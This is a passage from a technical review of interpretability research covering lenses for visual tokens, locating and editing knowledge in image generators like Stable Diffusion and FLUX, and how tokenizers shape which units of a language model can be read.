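In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compare visual tokens with words in context. They run about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and store the words' vectors at eight layers. They then find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a visual token and use the corresponding words as its description. For example, the token for a patch of a clock tower might be closest to "clocks" in a phrase about a stone tower.

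GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch or the image, and it agreed with the researchers in 84% of 1,020 cases. Across 15 models, LatentLens gave a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Some of these fits are luck, since only one of the five words had to fit. But a model whose connector had trained for only 100 steps scored about 12%, so luck explains only a small part of the result.

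In nine of the models, Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, on detailed captions, and combined three encoders with three language models. They give exact averages for four of these combinations, along with a score from 1 to 10 for the quality of each model's captions:

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | LatentLens | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, SigLIP | 7.1% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
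| LLaMA3-8B, DINOv2 | 7.2% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B, SigLIP | 10.8% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B, CLIP | 34.3% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

Most of the differences in readability that the logit lens shows between models disappear with LatentLens. Under the logit lens, the tokens in the LLaMA3 models seem to contain almost nothing, and CLIP with OLMo seems far easier to read than DINOv2. With LatentLens, DINOv2's tokens are as readable as CLIP's, even though DINOv2 saw no captions in pretraining and its models write clearly worse ones. VISTA similarly reports that the labels transfer with all three encoders, and that only their spatial precision is worse with the weaker ones.

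The connector's training task mattered much more than these encoder changes. Krojer and colleagues kept the same CLIP encoder and OLMo language model but trained the connector only to say whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture. The share of readable tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and most of the words that still fitted were generic, such as "background".

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported a fault in LatentLens. In three of the six released models they tested, readability had dropped sharply at some layers because a few stored text vectors had become the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension of the vectors removed the problem, and readability then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers. Two of these models had averaged only 33–35% before the fix, which could easily have been mistaken for a limitation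 of the models.

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, but a researcher can also run them. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) passes one token's vector through the rest of the language model while blocking attention to every other position. The token can then attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1. The final scores therefore depend on that vector and the model's weights, and no other patch can supply the answer.

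The main measure is how often the right word ranks in the top ten for at least one of an object's patches, averaged over layers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens averaged 54.7% over five kinds of concept, against 21.1% for the logit lens and 25.1% for the best other method. With iLens, the right word also appeared earlier, on average 31% of the way through the model instead of 68%. Its advantage over the best other method was much smaller in Qwen3.5-9B (60.7% against 57.5%).

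Because the later layers do substantial computation, they might produce a concept from what is typical, as with the yellow banana. The test with simple 3D shapes largely rules this out for colours, since a cube in those scenes can be any colour. In that test, iLens raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 14.6% to 59.3%.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also use the isolated path for edits. They calculate the gradient g of a concept's log-odds S with respect to the vector h, and take the smallest step that should bring S to a target value S*:

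h′ = h + g·(S* − S) / (‖g‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant. They then put h′ back into the ordinary model, with attention switched on again. In pictures of a single coloured object, these edits shifted the predictions of five released models towards the new concept, usually by much more than edits based on other lenses. None of these models had trained with VISTA's added loss. The failure of VISTA's edits without that loss may therefore reflect its fixed text directions more than any property of the visual tokens. But a scene with only one object cannot show whether an edit leaves other objects alone, which was the main strength of VISTA with DINOv2.

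The iLens results show that an object's name is often readable from the object's own patches in Qwen3-VL, whose encoder comes from the caption-trained SigLIP family. The results are for whole released models, so they do not isolate the encoder's effect. The test also does not check whether the same name is readable from other patches, so it can't replace VISTA's localization score.

### Peaks in the wrong place

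Better lenses explain why visual tokens can look unreadable, but not why "cat" would peak outside the cat in CLIP. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) offer a possible answer in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained SAEs on the final layer of three CLIP encoders, including one with the architecture that VISTA uses, then shifted each photograph by one patch and measured how far each feature's activation moved relative to the picture. Most features stayed on the same content. In the encoder with VISTA's architecture, about 15% jumped to other parts of the picture, which suggests that they respond to the image as a whole.

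These global features fire mainly on a few outlier patches, whose vectors are unusually long. In that encoder, their average activation was 171.6 on outlier patches and 2.7 on all others. The outliers tend to appear in plain background areas, and their positions can change when the photograph shifts by a single patch. A score based only on the strongest activation could easily select such a patch and leave out weaker but correct activations on the object.

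Ro and colleagues also found that the ordinary CLIP patches hold useful local information. Removing the local features lowered a linear probe's score for labelling the regions of a photograph from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the global features only lowered it to 26.4.

Consistent with this account, VISTA reports that only about 5 different patches per image ever held the strongest activation in the CLIP model, compared with about 9 in the DINOv2 model. LatentLens, by contrast, samples patches at random and so would seldom pick an outlier. Averaged over its models, only 11–16% of its descriptions named something elsewhere in the picture. But nobody has tested whether outliers cause CLIP's low localization score. Other large vision transformers have outliers too, and Krojer and colleagues found that DINOv2's visual token vectors were the longest of all. Repeating VISTA's test without the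 outlier patches would be a simple check.

An object may activate a feature even when the feature peaks on the wrong patch. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes a feature labelled "despair" that peaks on an irrelevant patch of background. Tracing the activation back through the encoder showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests such tracing on CLIP by starting with a blank image and adding patches one by one. Adding them in the order given by tracing restored a feature's activation much faster than adding the most active patches first.

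### Two meanings of "localizable"

In the human study by Colin and colleagues, DINOv2 had the lowest click score (71.0) and CLIP a much higher one (79.7). The click score measures whether a person who has seen examples of a feature can predict where it will respond in a new photograph. This need not contradict VISTA, though it seems to, because VISTA's score measures whether a vector's position matches that of the object it represents.

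The two studies also test different features. VISTA uses features that an SAE learned from text, and keeps only those whose labels name an object in the photograph. Colin and colleagues used features from each encoder's own SAE, chosen for their importance in classifying ImageNet pictures. Many of these have no simple name. A diffuse, unnamed DINOv2 feature would lower the click score, but VISTA would never test it. If DINOv2's patches also produce a clear "car" feature in the right place, the encoder would do well in VISTA despite doing badly on the click score.

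The two studies also examine different points in the system. Colin and colleagues examined the encoder's output, before any connector or language model, while VISTA measures what the language model contains after the connector has learned to imitate text. CLIP's results show how much VISTA's measurements depend on the language model. The human study used base-sized encoders, and VISTA used larger ones.

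The way each study determines the correct location may matter most. Colin and colleagues made their heat maps by hiding random parts of a photograph and recording how the feature's activation changed. Their maps therefore show which parts of the picture cause the activation, wherever in the encoder it occurs. Suppose a CLIP feature for cats peaks on a background patch but stops activating when the cat is hidden. The heat map would mark the cat, and a person who clicked on it would score well, but VISTA would count the feature as a miss.

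To learn what a feature responds to, it is right to locate the cause in the picture. But turning the cat into a dog by changing a few visual tokens requires knowing which tokens carry information about the cat, and a high click score doesn't guarantee that these are the tokens for the part of the picture that shows it.

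## Why could knowledge be located in some image generators and not in others?

Developers of image generators usually choose the text encoder early. In 2023, researchers traced the knowledge of artists, objects and public figures in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, to a single state in its text encoder, and edited it there in under a second. A year later, they found no such state in two newer generators. Both could still imitate Van Gogh's style, so they contained the knowledge, and the researchers suspected that their different text encoders made it harder to locate. Later studies located knowledge in generators with such encoders, which suggests that the tracing and editing methods were partly responsible for the earlier failure.

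### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image generator has two main parts. A frozen text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. A denoising network then starts from random noise and removes it gradually over many steps until a picture remains. In older generators this network is a U-Net, which processes the picture at successively lower resolutions and then works back up to full resolution.

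The denoising network reads the prompt through cross-attention layers. If h stands for the picture's vectors and e for the prompt's, each of these layers computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q = hW_Q, K = eW_K and V = eW_V,

and d is the length of a query or key vector. Each position in the picture compares its query with the key of every token in the prompt, and takes in most from the tokens that match best. In Stable Diffusion every cross-attention layer receives the same e, so the prompt can affect the picture only through the text encoder's output.

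Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, which learned to match captions with images. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so within a phrase, only the last token can draw on all the others. SD-XL, a later version, uses two CLIP-type encoders side by side. DeepFloyd IF uses T5, a Google language model that learned from text alone and whose tokens attend to both earlier and later tokens.

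### One state in Stable Diffusion's text encoder

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the artist's name in prompts such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", which removed the style from the picture, and then looked for the layers that could restore it. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched the original caption, because a picture has no single correct next word whose probability they could measure.

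In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could bring an attribute back, and which layers worked depended on the attribute. For example, restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects. In the text encoder, only one of the 24 layers, the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token, worked for every attribute.

That layer ends in a matrix W, so the team could edit it with a formula instead of further training. To remove Van Gogh's style, they paired captions that name him with captions that say only "painting". For each pair, k is the vector that reaches the matrix from the first caption, and v is what the original matrix W′ produces for the second. The new matrix minimises

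Σ‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²,

which has the exact solution

W = (λW′ + Σvkᵀ)(λI + Σkkᵀ)⁻¹.

If there is a single pair and k has length 1, the new output for k is (λW′k + v)/(λ + 1), a weighted average of the old output W′k and the replacement v. The output for any vector at right angles to k stays the same, which explains how an edit can change one artist and leave most other things alone.

The edit took under a second, about a thousandth of the time earlier methods needed for fine-tuning. When the team updated facts such as who is president of the United States, the pictures' similarity to the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while similarity to the new answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit to the text encoder's other self-attention layers had little effect.

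However, the edited model still produced images in Van Gogh's style when the prompt was "Starry Night painting", which has no words in common with his name. The edit had changed how the encoder processes the name, but the U-Net could still produce the style. The team had therefore probably located the link from a name to a style in the text encoder, rather than all of the generator's information about the style.

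### No single state in SD-XL or DeepFloyd

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei et al., 2024) repeated the tracing on newer generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder, had the same single state as before, but SD-XL and DeepFloyd did not. Only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net could restore an attribute, and the team found no layer with a strong effect in DeepFloyd's U-Net.

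They therefore introduced a different search, LocoGen, which looks only at the cross-attention layers:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
2. Choose a small number m, and give the second prompt to the first m cross-attention layers while all the others receive the first prompt.
3. Generate pictures and use CLIP to score how well they match the first prompt. For facts, score them against the second prompt, which contains the new answer.
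4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat until it reaches the end.
5. Keep the window with the lowest average score, or the highest for facts. The right m is the smallest for which some window passes a set threshold.

LocoGen considers only adjacent layers, which keeps the search short. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow 54,740 sets of three but only 68 windows of three adjacent layers. But LocoGen would miss an attribute that depends on two layers far apart.

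LocoGen also tests for something different from causal tracing. Causal tracing damages the prompt and tests whether any single layer can repair the image, while LocoGen leaves the prompt intact and tests which layers the attribute depends on. The two methods can give different results even for the same generator. In early Stable Diffusion, causal tracing located knowledge across much of the U-Net and attributed little of it to cross-attention, whereas LocoGen found that two neighbouring cross-attention layers controlled each attribute.

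The table shows the first layer of the window that LocoGen selected. The windows were two to five layers long. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, Midjourney.

| Generator | Text encoder | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | CLIP | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
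| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | larger CLIP | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | two CLIP-type encoders | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | 22 | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | depends on the prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president |

To check these locations, five people compared pictures from before and after the prompt change for every generator except DeepFloyd, rating the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The team reports that 92.6% of the ratings were above 1, which is a lenient standard. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 87% of those for facts, 62% for objects and only 38% for styles. The located layers clearly matter, but other layers seem to contribute a good deal to style.

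### Where the quick edit worked

LocoEdit, the companion method, changes the key and value matrices of the located layers using a formula similar to the earlier one. It worked on all three versions of Stable Diffusion and on OpenJourney, although it removed styles less thoroughly from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it performed about as well as the 2023 method on styles, better on facts, and slightly worse on objects.

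On DeepFloyd, LocoEdit produced meaningless pictures, even at the layers where swapping the prompt had worked. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 encoder, because LocoEdit changes only what the layers do with the subject's last token, and T5 can put the important information in other tokens.

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Follow the Flow*. They generated pictures from the vector of one token at a time, replacing all the others with filler. In FLUX, a newer generator that also uses T5, one or two tokens were usually enough to draw the whole item, but their position varied. For instance, the vector for "Gate" could produce all of "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge". So T5 does concentrate an item's meaning, but an editing method has to find the right token first.

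### Was the text encoder responsible?

Basu and colleagues conclude from their tracing that a single state appears only when a generator uses a CLIP encoder by itself. But SD-XL and DeepFloyd also have larger denoising networks, more cross-attention layers and different training data than the early versions of Stable Diffusion. DeepFloyd's cross-attention also works differently, because its keys and values include the image's own vectors. Since SD-XL is the only generator they tested with two CLIP-type encoders, and DeepFloyd the only one with T5, they can't tell whether the encoders or these other differences explain the result.

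Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a larger CLIP encoder but keeps the single state, so the encoder's size alone is unlikely to be the cause. OpenJourney has the same LocoGen locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so fine-tuning on new pictures doesn't seem to move them. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 have similar U-Nets but different text encoders, and their locations for objects and facts differ by one or two layers. The encoder could explain this difference, but the difference is small, and the two versions were also trained separately.

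The tracing method may explain why no single state was found in SD-XL. If noise enters both encoders and the researcher restores one state in one of them, the other encoder still sends the denoising network a corrupted prompt. Each encoder could therefore have a state like the one in early Stable Diffusion, and tracing would miss both. Restoring the matching states in both encoders together would be an easy way to check this.

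T5 also makes knowledge harder to locate. Its tokens attend in both directions, so noise on "Van Gogh" can reach every other token in the first layer, including those before the name. Restoring one token leaves the rest corrupted. In CLIP, fewer tokens are corrupted because those before the name cannot attend to it.

The best evidence against a general problem with T5 comes from DeepFloyd itself. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that control lettering, such as the word on a sign. They gave one layer at a time a prompt with a different word, then read the resulting image with text-recognition software. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers had a strong effect. In DeepFloyd, only layer 17 of 22 did, across many words and scenes.

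Changing the prompt at that layer alone cut the match with the old word from 0.55 to 0.26 and raised the match with the new one from 0.24 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the new prompt also described a different scene, the pictured scene stayed much closer to the original description. So a generator with a T5 encoder can have a fixed location for one kind of content. But drawing letters given in the prompt is a different task from supplying a fact such as who the British monarch is, so DeepFloyd's locations for facts may still depend on the prompt.

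Testing the text encoder's role properly would mean training the same denoising network on the same pictures once with CLIP, once with two CLIP-type encoders and once with T5, then applying the same search to each trained model.

### Does editing work best where tracing points?

In the 2023 study, the edit worked at only one self-attention layer in the text encoder, the one that tracing had identified. This result could suggest that researchers have to locate knowledge before they can edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

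Causal tracing measured how much factual information each layer carried for each of 652 facts that the model knew. The next step was to try overwriting each fact at different layers with ROME, which makes a small change to one feed-forward matrix. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

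These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But the result matters for the same reason. If an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at one layer can't confirm that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and with another way of locating facts. Even when they designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

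One suggestion is that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, tracing shows where a fact passes through the model, while editing depends on where a change can still affect the output.

Edits to Stable Diffusion can also succeed far from the layer that tracing singles out. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edited the CLIP text encoder of version 1.4 at feed-forward layers 7 and 9, although tracing had singled out the first self-attention layer. Across 100 edits, such as changing who is Prince of Wales, the new answer appeared in 93% of pictures for the original prompt and 87% of pictures for related prompts. Pictures for similar but unrelated prompts, such as "Prince Harry", stayed correct 95% of the time.

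The difference probably comes from how the two methods choose the new value. The 2023 edit copies what one layer would have produced for the replacement caption. In a late layer, the copied value may have too little effect, because earlier layers have already added "Van Gogh" to the residual stream. ReFACT instead searches for a value that brings the encoder's final output close to its output for the replacement caption, so it can compensate for what the earlier layers added. Arad and colleagues also found that the best layer depends on the edit, and that facial expressions are easier to change in lower layers.

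LocoGen selects layers by changing their input and looking at the resulting picture, so its way of locating knowledge is already close to editing. This wasn't enough for editing to work in DeepFloyd, where LocoGen found layers that controlled the picture, but the formula for rewriting them relied on the wrong token.

### Newer generators

Many generators since 2024 use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also pass text and picture tokens through the network together, and each layer updates both. LocoGen doesn't suit these models because it gives a layer text vectors fresh from the encoder, whereas a deep layer normally receives vectors that earlier layers have already changed. Staniszewski and colleagues solve this by running the whole generator on the second prompt, saving the keys and values that each layer computes from the text, and inserting them one layer at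 a time into a run on the first prompt.

They used this method on Stable Diffusion 3, which combines CLIP and T5 encoders, and found that one of its 24 layers controls lettering. Editing that layer was better at removing the old word than at producing the new one. The match with the old word fell from 0.54 to 0.27, while the match with the new word rose only from 0.23 to 0.33.

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) searched for a much wider range of knowledge, including celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and the styles of 1,108 artists. They studied PixArt-α, which has a T5 encoder; SANA, whose encoder is a small language model from the Gemma family; and FLUX, which has both CLIP and T5 encoders. Of these two, T5 is the one that supplies a separate vector for each token, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025).

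Instead of testing every window, Zarei and colleagues rank the layers by how much the words for the target, such as "Van Gogh", contribute to the picture. For text token j and picture position i, the contribution is the length of the vector that attention passes from one to the other, summed over the attention heads:

‖Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O‖,

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ the token's value vector and W_O the head's output matrix. They average this over positions, prompts and random starting points. To check the ranking, they give the top layers a neutral prompt ("a painting" instead of "Van Gogh") and see whether the target disappears. In PixArt-α, the ranking reduced style similarity nearly as much as an exhaustive search over windows of six neighbouring layers (by 0.070 against 0.081), at about a twenty-eighth of the cost.

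Knowledge could be located in all three generators, but it was concentrated to different degrees. In SANA it sat in a narrow set of layers, while in PixArt-α it was more spread out. In FLUX, changing the prompt at two of the 57 layers noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but knowledge of animals was more spread out. Concentration also varied by artist within PixArt-α, where four of the 28 layers were enough to remove about 80% of the styles, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12.

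The 2024 pattern therefore holds only in part. Locations still vary with the generator and the content, as they did in DeepFloyd, but researchers can find them even when the generator uses a T5 encoder. Neither 2025 study repeated the original tracing inside the text encoder, so they don't show whether newer generators have a single state like Stable Diffusion's.

Editing has also worked with T5. Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only five of PixArt-α's layers to remove each of 30 artists' styles. This removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole network, did less damage to related styles, and used roughly 30% less memory. So the failure on DeepFloyd looks more like a limitation of LocoEdit's formula than of T5. But they compared this only with fine-tuning the whole network, so we don't know whether five other layers would have worked as well, which is worth testing given the results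 from GPT-J.

In FLUX, the relevant information may be in the padding, the filler tokens that bring a prompt up to a fixed length, rather than in the words. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studies how FLUX edits a user's picture according to an instruction. Copying the text vectors from one run into another transferred the colour or style of the first run's picture. Copying only the padding worked almost as well, but copying only the words of the instruction almost never worked. A researcher who searched only the tokens that name a colour or style would have missed this information.

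The same experiment would make little sense on Qwen-Image-Edit, a comparable generator. In FLUX, researchers can study how the denoising network moves information about the user's picture into the text vectors. Qwen-Image-Edit's text encoder is a vision-language model that receives the picture together with the instruction, so the text vectors already contain information about the picture before the denoising network starts.

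## In what units does a tokenizer let a language model be read?

LocoEdit probably failed on DeepFloyd because it targeted the wrong token, and ordinary language models pose a similar problem. Most tools read or change the vector at a single token, and the tokenizer, which is fixed before training begins, determines what the tokens are.

### From letters to tokens

Suppose a developer builds a byte-pair tokenizer from a tiny sample of text in which "bug" appears five times, "bugs" three times and "hug" twice. The most common pair of neighbouring letters is u and g, which occurs 10 times, so the first merge creates the token "ug". The most common pair is then b and "ug", which occurs 8 times, so the second merge creates "bug". If the developer stops there, "bug" is one token, "bugs" becomes "bug" and "s", and "hug" becomes "h" and "ug".

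To split new text, the tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcd" after a space. If the merge of b and c comes before that of c and d, the tokens are "a" and "bcd". If the merge of c and d comes first, they are "ab" and "cd".

Most tokenizers also cut the text at spaces before they merge anything. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) points out that "New York" can then never be a single token, however common it is. Many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front.

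Each vocabulary entry has one row in the embedding matrix and one in the unembedding matrix, and every layer of the model has one vector per token. Probes, SAEs, causal tracing and the logit lens usually work on these vectors one at a time. The word "bugs" from the example has no vector of its own and no row in either matrix.

### How models put words back together

Language models do seem to represent such words as wholes, however. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took 10,000 English words that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits into two to four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the fragments between words, keeping first fragments first and last fragments last. At layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a simple probe on the last token's vector distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. On the second-to-last token of longer words, the same kind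 of probe reached only 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out which word the vector represented. This method inserts a vector into a new prompt and lets the model describe it. The prompt asked the model to repeat a word, and the vector took the word's place. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced 64% of the multi-token words, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. It could not reproduce 22.6% of the words from any layer's vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", but the vectors might instead contain them in a form that doesn't work as input.

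Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how a model rebuilds a word from its fragments. They split words that have their own token and measured canonicity, the cosine similarity between the last fragment's vector and the intact word's vector near the end of the model. Canonicity also predicts the model's output. Llama 2's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of the highest-scoring fifth of splits, compared with 24% of the lowest-scoring fifth. For example, the model handles "advanced" well when it is split into "ad" and "vanced", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

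Busigin and Pinter then compared pairs of splits that share their last fragment, so any difference in the result must come from what attention brings over from the first. Llama 2 rebuilds "poor" from "po" and "or", for example, but not "error" from "err" and "or". They copied the attention output at the last fragment in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one. Across about 6,400 such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way to the successful word.

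In other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", the first fragment ("fo") is the same and the last one differs. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward block's output at layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal about the earlier fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines the two. Attention carries much less signal between separate words. Copying its output closed 6% of the gap for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

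The attention step is partly visible in the weights. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) analysed GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model on any text, and found that the layer favours nearby tokens and tokens that belong together. In one attention head, for instance, the best match for "tarian" in the whole vocabulary is "Liber".

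The feed-forward block's role is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues think that it looks up the whole word in its weights. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scaled the block's output from zero to its normal strength. But scaling the result of a lookup could also produce a smooth rise, so this test doesn't settle the question.

Both steps occur in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, and are mostly complete within the first 6–30% of the layers. The depth depends on the positional encoding, the method a model uses to track word order. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention the distance between two tokens, need one to five layers. Older models that learn a separate vector for each position need five to ten. The two groups do not divide by size, tokenizer or training data. Busigin and Pinter suggest that the older models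 first have to compute which token comes just before each one, but they have not tested this. Positional encoding is an upstream choice, and here it seems to determine how deep in the network researchers have to look for a word.

Words split into more tokens also take more layers to assemble. In Llama 2, the last token has most of the information it needs by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words, because the middle tokens pass information along.

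A simple probe can predict from an early layer whether the rebuilding will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the vectors of successful splits, subtracted the average for failed ones, and scored new splits along the resulting direction. At layer 2 of Llama 2, the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure) was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These figures compare only the best and worst fifths of the splits, so borderline cases would be harder to classify.

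All these experiments use words that have their own token. The tokenizer always splits rare names and technical terms into pieces, so Busigin and Pinter had no single-token version to compare with and could not check whether the model rebuilds these words in the same way.

### Reading and editing at the right token

An interpretability tool can miss a word by reading the vector at the wrong token. If the tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", the vector at "un" cannot depend on the rest of the word, since each token attends only to itself and earlier ones.

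An analysis can also look at the wrong layer, and the right layer depends on the tool. In Llama 2, the last token of a two-piece word contains most of the necessary information by layer 2, and Patchscopes works best on layers 5 to 7. Kaplan and colleagues also matched the last token's vector against the model's input embeddings. This method identified artificially split words well only from about layer 8, peaking above 80% at layer 15. A researcher who used it at layer 4 would wrongly conclude that the model had not yet recognised the word.

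Such problems could be worse in languages that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports that concept directions taken from the final token were most consistent in English, followed by Hausa and then Yoruba. It leaves open whether the tokenizer is the cause, and differences in the amount of training text could also explain the order. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared SAE features for the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script and found almost no correlation (0.055) between the difference in token count and feature overlap. But this was a weak test, because the two versions differed by only one or two tokens on average.

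The choice of token matters a great deal for editing. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, normally change what feed-forward layers do with the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Space Needle". *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested edits at the last token of the whole question instead. The table gives the share of questions the edited models answered correctly.

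| Method | Position of the edit | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | subject's last token | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| ROME | question's last token | 44.1% | 23.6% |
| MEMIT | subject's last token | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT | question's last token | 37.6% | 27.1% |

A likely reason is that the vector at the end of a question depends on the whole question's wording, so a paraphrase produces a vector that no longer matches the one the edit was designed for. By contrast, MEMIT's success hardly depended on which layers it changed, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work at almost any layer.

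The drop reflects how these two methods work. The last token of a question can be edited, and Deng and colleagues' own method edits there and does better than earlier methods by training a whole transformer layer to produce the desired vector. They did not try editing an earlier fragment of the subject, so their results show how much the position matters but not how much damage an awkward split of a name would do.

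### What the logit lens can name

Even at the right token and layer, the logit lens can return only single entries from the model's vocabulary, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes for multi-token words.

A word that does have a row may have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In a small Qwen3.5 model, the logit lens scores "bug" far above "insect". But "bug" has the same row whether it means a software fault or an animal, so its score alone doesn't show which meaning the model represents.

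Their method splits the score into parts. It trains an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix, so that the row w for a token becomes

w = μ + Σ zᵢdᵢ + r,

where μ is the average row, the dᵢ are feature directions shared by the whole vocabulary, zᵢ is the amount of feature i in this row, and r is the remaining error. If h is the vector that the lens compares with the rows, the token's score is

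h·w = h·μ + Σ zᵢ(h·dᵢ) + h·r.

The amounts zᵢ are the same in every context, but h·dᵢ changes with the sentence. In the example, the features that do most to make "bug" score higher than "insect" are about software defects.

He and colleagues tested this on sentences labelled with the intended sense of a word. They picked eight features for each sense and assigned new sentences to the sense whose features contributed most. Accuracy across three models was 79.8% to 92.3%, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the labels before picking the features. A simple probe on the whole vector scored 92.0% to 97.1%. The vector therefore contains the sense, and the logit lens hides it by adding everything up into one number. Each word had to be a single token, so the tokenizer limited even this test to 20 words in the two Qwen models and 13 in the Llama-based one.

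The opposite problem occurs when one meaning has several rows, such as "London" in English and in Chinese. Some newer lenses learn from a sample of text how to convert a middle layer's vectors into the final layer's coordinates. He and colleagues trained such lenses on English and on Chinese text and applied them to the same vectors. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses trained on different texts in the same language disagreed for only 1–10%. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed, the same feature still contributed most to both top scores in about 60% of cases. Getting English words from a lens on a Chinese prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model "thinks in English".

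The breakdown into features is approximate. For one small Gemma 4 model, replacing the unembedding matrix with its reconstruction kept the top token the same for only 33% of vectors. The method also explains only the scores of existing tokens, so it can't be used to identify a word that has no row in the matrix.

### Features that stand for tokens

SAEs don't take their features from the vocabulary, but their training still favours features that respond to particular tokens. The vector at a token often depends heavily on that token and the one or two before it, and common tokens appear millions of times in the training text. The SAE can therefore reduce its error a lot by devoting features to common tokens.

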